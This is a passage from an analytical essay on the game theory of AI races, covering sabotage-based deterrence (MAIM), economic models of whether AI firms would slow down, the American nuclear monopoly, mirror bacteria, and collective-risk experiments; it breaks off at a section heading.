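Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is realistic. Advanced AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily. Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Khoja consider the laboratories' security poor, and they add that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to protect itself against all this would fall behind its competitors. Spies and military hackers need no new orders, since their job already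 includes watching rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect states to threaten sabotage even if nobody adopts MAIM as a policy. They want governments to make the threats safer by explaining what would provoke sabotage, agreeing on the steps of the ladder, accepting inspections and not fortifying their data centres.

Unlike the nuclear threat of retaliation, this is a threat to wreck a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

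The larger the prize for winning, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter a state from racing. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to a state, racing alone is worth 4 if nobody interferes, and racing is worth 2 if the rival wrecks the project. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth 4 − 2s, so restraint is better when s is above one half. If winning were worth 20 instead of 4, sabotage would have to succeed more than 94 per cent of the time. The belief that superintelligence brings domination gives each state a stronger motive to sabotage its rival, but it also makes the rival harder to deter.

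Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state gives up its programme whether it halts or is attacked, so it loses nothing by racing. In the example, a sabotaged racer would then also get 3, and racing would be at least as good as restraint however often sabotage succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined racer, which would have to spend money on defences and so reveal its intentions. Their better answer is that states would threaten attacks only over the most dangerous methods. A state that gave those up would keep its programme, so it would lose more from an attack than from restraint.

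### Root's sequence of games

Hendrycks and colleagues treat sabotage as a punishment that neither side should have to use. Root's model of the United States and China begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which both countries use sabotage.

The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. Root's game does have an equilibrium, but it is a bad one, because a country gains from sabotaging another even when the other has done nothing wrong. This is a problem for MAIM because deterrence requires a promise as well as a threat. As Schelling pointed out, a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step works only on people who expect to be safe if they stand still. A country that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to restrain itself.

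Root then adds "wonder weapons", which a breakthrough in AGI might suddenly make possible. To illustrate with numbers that are not Root's, suppose that gaining a lead over a cooperative rival becomes worth 20 instead of 4, and falling behind becomes worth −20 instead of 0. Both countries still choose sabotage, but each now stands to lose far more if it is the only one to cooperate.

Next, the two countries play repeatedly. Repetition makes restraint possible in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but Root finds that it makes this competition worse. A lead that can become permanent is enough to produce such a result. Return to the payoffs of the first table, and suppose that a country that cheats has a chance w of a breakthrough that brings it 4 in every later round. Otherwise it faces an endless race and gets 2 in each. Cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least

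1/(2(1 − w)).

The patience needed is 0.5 when w is 0, as before, and 0.83 when w is 0.4. Once w reaches 0.5, no amount of patience is enough. Above that point, patience makes cheating more tempting, because a patient country values lasting dominance more.

Root also gives the countries the option of a preemptive strike. Suppose a country would lose L if its rival made a breakthrough, puts the chance of that at b, and would lose W from a strike and the war that followed. Striking is better when bL is larger than W. If domination by the rival would be ten times as bad as the war, a 10 per cent chance is enough to justify a strike, even though nine in ten strikes at that threshold would hit a project that was not going to succeed. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has a reason to strike first.

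Only Root's last addition improves matters. It assumes that development brings dangers that accumulate, including misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology to others. A 5 per cent annual risk, which may look small beside a decisive prize, compounds to about 40 per cent over ten years, and both countries bear it. If such dangers push the payoff from sabotaging a cooperative rival below the payoff from joint cooperation, the game becomes a stag hunt. Root thinks this could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. But mutual sabotage is also an equilibrium of a stag hunt, so the countries would still have to trust each other.

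### Objections and replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the features that make nuclear deterrence work and find few of them in AI. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a ban on intelligence recursion would set the red line at the last possible moment. AI takes over research gradually, developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can gain abilities after its training ends.

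Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that vague lines can deter. American generals have said that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though it is unclear what counts as devastating. But a rival might not notice a laboratory handing the last part of its research over to machines, which is much less visible than a national blackout. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

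Counting chips can miss progress in AI because better methods can replace some chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state might miss a similar breakthrough, or mistake a large cloud computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Spying would help it tell the difference, but the spies could also steal the methods they were watching, which would speed up the race. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state must be able to see a breach before it can credibly threaten to punish one. To avoid this problem, a state would have to threaten something unconnected with dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail.

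Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Rendall and colleagues partly support this, as they think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. But states have options besides MAIM and an unrestrained race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each keeps up with the other and prepares its society for accidents and misuse. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment would justify a strike. If he is wrong, the promise would be hardest to keep when it mattered most.

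The threat of sabotage might also lead to war, or fail because the other side can threaten war in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American threat to answer some cyberattacks with nuclear weapons could also deter sabotage. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage stopped working, governments might consider missile strikes, which could escalate to nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think that escalating in smaller steps would give a rival time to back down, and that states will come to see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. Their comparison with Iran is less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

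A country can also use threats to protect its own effort to win a race. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative policy in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centres and hide its progress. They admit that this is risky, but it would keep open the possibility that the United States wins.

Even a willing saboteur may not be able to stop a project that uses many sites. Developers could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move their work elsewhere. If a project could survive at any one of ten sites, and each attack had a 90 per cent chance of success, the saboteur would stop it only 35 per cent of the time. MIRI reports that in what it calls a limited sample of war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja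 rely on such large facilities being expensive to hide or fortify, and would treat a state that did so as hostile.

Mazarr instead recommends that the United States disperse and protect its AI facilities so that nobody could gain by attacking them. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence, which rested on each side's inability to win by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. If AI brings gradual gains, protected data centres would be stabilising, like missiles in submarines, and both sides could relax. But if AI brings sudden domination, they would be destabilising, more like a shield over cities, because they would let a state finish its bid for domination in safety.

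### Threats as part of a treaty

A threat of sabotage could supply the penalty f that a treaty alone lacks. It is more credible than the threat of an endless race, because a state that sabotages a dangerous project also removes a danger to itself. Unlike an endless race, sabotage can also work before the decisive technology arrives, so it doesn't depend on a later round. These advantages matter little if the saboteur fears nuclear retaliation.

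Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless each could detect and stop a violation. A treaty could in turn strengthen deterrence by defining violations, giving inspectors access and prohibiting unprovoked sabotage. Each country would then have reason to expect that it would be safe if it complied, which it lacks in Root's first game.

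In *Time* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed that states agree to a moratorium on the most advanced AI and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If many states signed, one of them could enforce the treaty alone, so holding a large group together would matter less. But each member would prefer that another carry out the attack and face the reprisals, which would leave them in a game of chicken over who had to enforce the treaty.

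## How large the prize and the danger are

People who agree on the game theory can still disagree about whether to race because they estimate the prize and the shared danger differently. Two economic models from autumn 2026 show how the sizes of the prize and the danger determine the outcome when the players are AI companies. There is much less evidence about how large either one actually is.

### Whether two firms would slow down by themselves

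In September 2026 Amodei asked AI developers to "pace the frontier" by holding back the most advanced systems while safety research caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the companies already ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

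In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). It can change speed at any moment and immediately sees what its rival has done. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, level with safety.

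A firm's profits grow at rate a with its own progress and shrink at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b. If both race, each firm's profits grow at a − b, and if both pace, they grow at g(a − b). Let r be the rate at which firms discount later profits, and suppose that disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. For each unit of profit a firm earns now, a joint race is worth 1/(r − (a − b) + λ) and joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)). Pacing is worth more when

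λ > (1 − g)(a − b).

Below this cutoff the firms will race. A firm that races never falls behind, so whatever the other firm does, it earns at least as much as it would if both raced, and it faces the same danger. If pacing is worth less to it than a joint race, no promise or threat can keep it pacing. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, an endless race is the only possible outcome.

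Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race regardless. The leader can keep both safe by slowing to speed g until the rival catches up. This reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)a. The rival's progress hurts it whether it slows or not, so b drops out. Slowing is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)a. Above that second cutoff, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow even for a rival it did not trust. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

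| a | b | g | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | λ below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | above 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | λ below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | above 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | λ below 0.05 | 0.05 to 1 | above 1 |

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets firms that pace go faster and so give up less growth, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect outweighs the first. If the danger rises steadily with the distance ahead of safety, a race is still possible at some levels of danger, even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can.

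In the terms used earlier, the firms are in deadlock below the lower cutoff and in a stag hunt between the two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the stag hunt, with a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and a danger equivalent to a λ of 0.9. A leader that races at once earns 0.345 for each unit of its current profit. If it slows down and the rival races anyway, it earns 0.340. If it slows down and the rival then paces with it, the same formulas give 0.370. Slowing down therefore loses the leader 0.005 if the rival races and gains it 0.025 if the rival paces, so the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a one in six chance that the rival will pace with it.

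Pacing also has to begin before capability gets far ahead of safety. After that, the firms would have to pause for a long time while still exposed to the danger of what they had built, and in the model they keep racing instead. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress from each other.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results "might also apply" to the United States and China. A firm in the model loses only its profits in a disaster, so it will run risks that a government answerable for its citizens' lives should refuse. That would make pacing easier for states. On the other hand, military rivals gain little from advancing together, which brings b close to a. As the last row of the table shows, joint pacing then means giving up almost nothing, but a race remains stable up to the same level of danger as before, so trust matters over a much wider range of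 danger levels.

### Separating the prize from the shared hazard

A company has two selfish reasons to hurry. It may win a prize by finishing first, and it bears only part of the danger its haste creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures these two incentives separately. In the model, three laboratories pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. The first to finish has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a late finisher can still win.

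Suppose one of three laboratories considers finishing a month later. It loses 0.25 per cent of what it stands to gain because the money comes later, and another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize fall. It will wait only if its delay raises the chance that everyone survives by at least 2.75 per cent. Since each laboratory causes a third of the danger, a delay by all three would have to raise that chance by 8.25 per cent before any of them would choose to wait. If a rule bound all three equally, their odds of the prize would not change and each would benefit from the whole reduction in danger, so a gain of 0.25 per cent would be enough.

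| What a laboratory takes into account | Gain in survival needed to wait a month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the danger (a race) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and a third of the danger | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
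| No prize for speed, and all the danger (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap in danger between the race and the common rule. If the laboratories already count all the danger they add, this closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two figures is about 65 per cent. The prize matters less when the danger is lower. If a race carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule would cut it to about 4 per cent, and the prize would account for an average of 44 per cent of the difference.

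These figures look more precise than they are, because the main inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. Discounting and the shared hazard can explain only a small part of such haste, so the contest was bound to explain most of it. The fit fails if the danger of a full-speed race is below about 12 per cent or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The case for delay also depends on safety researchers using the extra time well. Gan finds that if they learned nothing in the meantime, even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down, because each extra month would only add exposure to the danger.

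The model also shows that one cautious laboratory can do little alone. If it alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. On 29 September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They voluntarily promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, making every laboratory spend five times as much of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 per cent, because the laboratories race faster in response. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4 per cent.

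### What the American nuclear monopoly brought

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. No country has since had such a clear lead in such a powerful weapon. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though the Soviet Union also declared war on Japan that same week. It also allowed the United States to bring most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe.

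The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not allow Washington to dictate terms to Moscow. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but an airlift of food and coal sustained the city until the blockade ended in May 1949.

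The monopoly was less useful than it looks, partly because the United States had only a few dozen bombs at the end of 1947. They could have badly hurt the Soviet Union but not disarmed it, and the Red Army could still have overrun much of Europe. Some Americans argued for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but Truman's government rejected the idea. The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In mid-1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists closely copied the American design, which spies had given them.

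The example weakens the claim that a four-year lead in a decisive weapon must bring lasting power, but it doesn't show that the Soviets thought the prize was small. Stalin made his own programme an urgent priority as soon as the Americans had used the bomb. Countries can race for a weapon that brings the winner little if they are frightened enough of what a rival might do with it.

### How decisive a lead in AI would be

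Aschenbrenner and those who agree with him expect AI to give a decisive advantage that the bomb did not, because superintelligence might disarm a rival rather than only threaten it. Abiri replies that such arguments "assume temporary speed advantages translate into permanent strategic positions". According to Abiri, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet Chinese models were catching up quickly, mainly because developers everywhere were learning to do more with the same chips. Ted Cruz said the American lead was about six months in September 2026, which is small given the difference in resources.

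Both sides could be right if AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway through the takeoff and only three more to finish. By the same formulas, a rival six months behind would be less than a third of the way through when the leader finished. A six-month lead that means little today could therefore become a very large difference in ability, but it would still last only six months unless the leader used that time to stop its rival. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for eight times as long and chose not to stop the Soviet Union, although it lacked the means to disarm it safely.

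Some sceptics deny that AI is a prize only one side can win. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) point out that one country's use of a model does not prevent another from using it. Anybody can download and run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example. A company can shut foreigners out, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but it has to choose to do so. Babic and Wong therefore see a stag hunt, in which countries gain more by trading and by preventing accidents and misunderstandings together than by working alone.

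Their argument is strong for medicine, software and most other commercial uses. It is weaker for military uses, because generals want weapons that give them an advantage over the enemy, and two sides can't share an advantage. In Gan's model of how sharing might work among companies, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and Gan warns that publication would also reach foreign rivals.

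Other sceptics think the two countries are not racing at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the argument that talk of a contest for global dominance began in the West as "a fiction" and that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, likewise blames "US-associated actors" for nearly all of the talk of a race. Some of those actors benefit from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies have opposed rules such as limits on the use of copyrighted material by arguing that the rules would help China win.

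If these sceptics are right, the problem is much easier to solve than one that needs a treaty between rivals, because the American government could impose a common rule on its own companies. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also contains evidence against them. It quotes reporters who found that President Biden's senior officials, in private, always returned to the goal of staying ahead of China, and it cites a Bank of China plan to invest a trillion yuan in the industry. This evidence shows that both governments take the competition seriously, though it doesn't prove that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. American officials who believe there is a race will act as if there is one.

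### How far estimates of the danger differ

Gan collects several estimates of the danger. The AI Futures Project gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that AI with the wrong goals takes over by 2100 at 25 per cent. In surveys of AI researchers, the median probability given for extremely bad outcomes is between 5 and 10 per cent. The 75 per cent estimates are for a reckless race that may never happen, while the surveys and Samotsvety's forecast also cover futures in which people are careful or powerful AI does not arrive. This explains part of the spread, and the rest comes from disagreement about a disaster nobody has yet observed.

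Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how much depends on this range. Suppose each figure is the chance of disaster during an 18-month race, disaster is equally likely at any time in the race, and safety advances at half of full speed. In the slow case, a firm's own progress raises its profits by about 22 per cent a year, and its rival's progress takes away about half of that growth (a = 0.2 and b = 0.1). In the fast case, a and b are both twice as high.

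| Chance of disaster in 18 months | Yearly rate, λ | Slow growth in profits | Fast growth in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | only racing | only racing |
| 10% | 0.07 | racing or pacing | only racing |
| 25% | 0.19 | only pacing | racing or pacing |
| 75% | 0.92 | only pacing | only pacing |

The median researcher and the AI Futures Project would therefore predict opposite behaviour from the same two firms. The timing of the danger matters as much as its size. If the 25 per cent chance were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the risk would be about 0.4 per cent a year, and the firms would race in either case. A company has much less reason to slow down when warned that disaster may come some time this century than when warned about its next model.

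### Mirror bacteria, where the prize is small

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use almost only one form of each. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. Scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made of such molecules throughout. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one, and published a supporting 299-page technical report. Several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a goal of their own research, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

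They feared that immune systems might not recognise the bacteria, that the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria could not attack them, and that the bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants everywhere. Everyone would share that danger, but it is hard to see what anyone would gain by taking the risk, because laboratories can make useful mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces. According to an article in Think Global Health, it is hard to imagine why anybody would want a weapon that harms everyone indiscriminately, except an extremist group with that aim.

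For mirror life, b in the commons problem is close to zero and c is enormous, so each state does best to hold back even if others do not. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), reaches the same conclusion. It recommends that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, "even if other actors are suspected of pursuing it", and work with China on collective restraint. It also warns that secrecy and hostile talk could create a competition where none exists. Few strategists would give the United States the same advice about AI.

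Formal limits have still come slowly. In February 2026, Tom Ireland reported in *Danger in the mirror* that there was still no moratorium. UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended one, and several American funders had said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, but Britain's main research funder had only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. In June the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, quoted in Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out*, wrote that experts agreed the risks "far outweigh any benefits".

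The strongest step so far came on 20 July with the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for dangerous experiments on biological agents. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms among these experiments. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and banning it would need further legislation. The policy also generally does not cover research done only on computers. It encourages other countries to stop such research too but does not bind them.

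Mirror life differs from AI in more than the size of the prize. By Ireland's account it is probably 10 to 30 years away, and the scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make it, so holding back has required almost no sacrifice. The hard cases come earlier in the research. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make some drugs easier to manufacture but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Scientists disagree about where to set the limit. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but he could accept one if nobody then put it in a cell.

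The danger is also less certain than the warning may imply. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria would escape the immune system is weaker, and Fady wants laboratories to test it. Scientists called for restraint without waiting for proof. The Singaporean foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations in September 2026 that it was "too late to call for a halt" to AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reports that he cited the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies stood to make.

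## What people do in experiments when a shared disaster threatens

In the economic models above, firms know the odds and always choose their best reply. Experimenters can test how closely real people behave like this by giving volunteers money and telling them they may lose it unless they cooperate. Interest in climate change prompted most of these experiments, but the games apply to any danger that strikes everyone once enough people have cut corners.

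### How likely the disaster has to be

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they faced a known chance of losing all of it. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

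| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | A player keeps, if all pay €20 | A player keeps on average, if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The results in the bottom row are less discouraging than they look, because only the groups facing a 90 per cent risk had a strong reason to cooperate. Half of those groups reached the target, and the rest narrowly missed it. At a 10 per cent risk, a group that paid nothing did better on average than one that reached the target, so the players had no common interest in reaching it. At 50 per cent, the average outcomes were equal.

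At that level of risk the game is mainly a stag hunt. If five players pay €20 each and the sixth pays nothing, the account stops at €100 and the sixth can expect to keep €4 instead of €20. If nobody else pays, one player can't raise €120 alone and might as well keep the money. But the game is also partly chicken, because no rule sets each player's share. A player who holds back early can hope that the others will make up the difference to protect their own savings. If several players try this, the group can run out of rounds just short of the target.

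### Known and unknown thresholds

In this game, a group with €120 is safe and a group with €118 is not. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that such a sharp threshold can replace a penalty, so that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played once in groups of ten.

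Each student had €11 and could buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each. The chips stood for cuts in pollution, though the instructions never mentioned the climate. Every purchased chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. There were only 100 cheap chips, so the group had to buy at least 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss.

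Without the threshold, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and pays the buyer back only 5, although it pays the group 50. With the threshold, a player does best to buy 15 chips if the other nine buy 15 each. If the player buys them, for €6, the group reaches 150 and the player ends with €12.50. If the player buys none, the group stops at 135 and the player ends with €2.75. This makes the game a stag hunt, which Barrett and Dannenberg call a coordination game.

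If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every number equally likely, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, on top of the usual 5. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the whole group, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but if the other nine players buy all of theirs, the tenth can leave out the ten expensive chips, save €10 and give up only €2 on average.

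Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If the threshold is known to be 150 but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, a player who buys nothing while the others buy 15 ends with at most €7.75, compared with €12.50 from buying 15. The average loss would have to fall below €5.25 before cheating left a player better off.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how precise the knowledge of the threshold has to be. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents it pays back. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth 15/R euros to the buyer. A player who expects the others to do their part should therefore buy as long as

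R ≤ 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

The theory predicts that a small loss of precision, from a range of 145 to 155 to a range of 140 to 160, will wreck cooperation. A second experiment tested three new ranges on 300 more students. The table combines the two experiments, with ten groups in each row. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

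| Threshold | Loss | Average chips bought | Groups certain to be safe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 154 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 117 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 113 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 | 25% |

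Cooperation broke down where the theory predicts, between the 145 to 155 row and the 140 to 160 row. In the first of these, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of escaping disaster. In the second, the best group bought only 139 chips, too few to have any chance. Across the last two rows, four groups bought enough for a 7 to 20 per cent chance, but none escaped.

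The theory was less accurate about how much people would buy. It predicted that players would buy nothing when the threshold was poorly known, but they bought 77 to 117 chips on average. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this partly to the cheap chips, which let a player be generous for a euro. In the 100 to 200 condition, 36 per cent of the players bought exactly ten chips.

Players who did not know the threshold proposed a higher average target, 166 chips compared with 152 when it was known, and pledged slightly more each, but then bought about half as many chips. In questionnaires afterwards, they said they had used their proposals to encourage others to pay, and some said they had avoided proposing the full 200 because it would sound less credible. Players who knew the threshold trusted each other more, since each could see that the others had good reason to keep their word.

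Even then, two of the ten groups with a known threshold and a fixed loss failed to reach the threshold, each because one player bought far less than promised. If ten players each independently keep a promise 98 per cent of the time, all ten keep their promises only about 82 per cent of the time.

These results weaken the hope that fear of a catastrophe will hold states to an agreement on AI. Nobody can say to within 10 per cent how capable a system would have to be to escape control. A treaty could set a precise, known limit on something else, such as computing power, but exceeding that limit would not itself cause a disaster, so the other states would have to punish violators. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about the climate and recommend penalties such as trade restrictions.

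### A warning that arrives halfway

Scientists may learn more about a danger as it approaches. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a late warning can save a group that began without knowing the threshold. The experiment used Milinski's game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Each started with $40 and lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. Unlike Milinski's students, they made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

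Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through the game, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Because groups with different information faced different odds of reaching the threshold, Hurlstone and colleagues compared how many groups had paid in at least $120.

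| What the group knew | Average paid in | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| $84 to $156 from round six | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| $108 to $132 from round six | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning raised payments immediately, while the vague one did little more than stop them from falling. With ten groups in each row, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance, but the rise in payments after the precise warning was statistically reliable. Only two of the groups that received the precise warning paid the $132 ($22 per player) that would have guaranteed their safety.

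The groups that never received a warning paid $101 in total, and Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best total for the group as a whole was about $107. These groups did not really fail to cooperate. The threshold could be anywhere up to $240, so complete safety would have cost them everything they had, whereas in Barrett and Dannenberg's game safety was always worth its price to the group. When people can't tell where a threshold lies, they may pay too little to guarantee safety because each leaves the cost to others, or because the group has sensibly decided to run some risk, and we can't tell which from the amount they pay.

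Nine in ten of the groups that knew the threshold succeeded, compared with five in ten of Milinski's in nearly the same game. The chance to make proposals and pledges probably explains much of this difference, though the two experiments used different people in different countries. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the computer made three players pay the maximum and three pay nothing for the first three rounds. Without communication, the three who had paid nothing, and so were richer, went on paying less than the others. When players could make pledges, the rich players signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor players believed them, and more groups avoided the disaster. Pledges worked in both experiments because the players knew what total they needed.

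### An AI race played for two pounds

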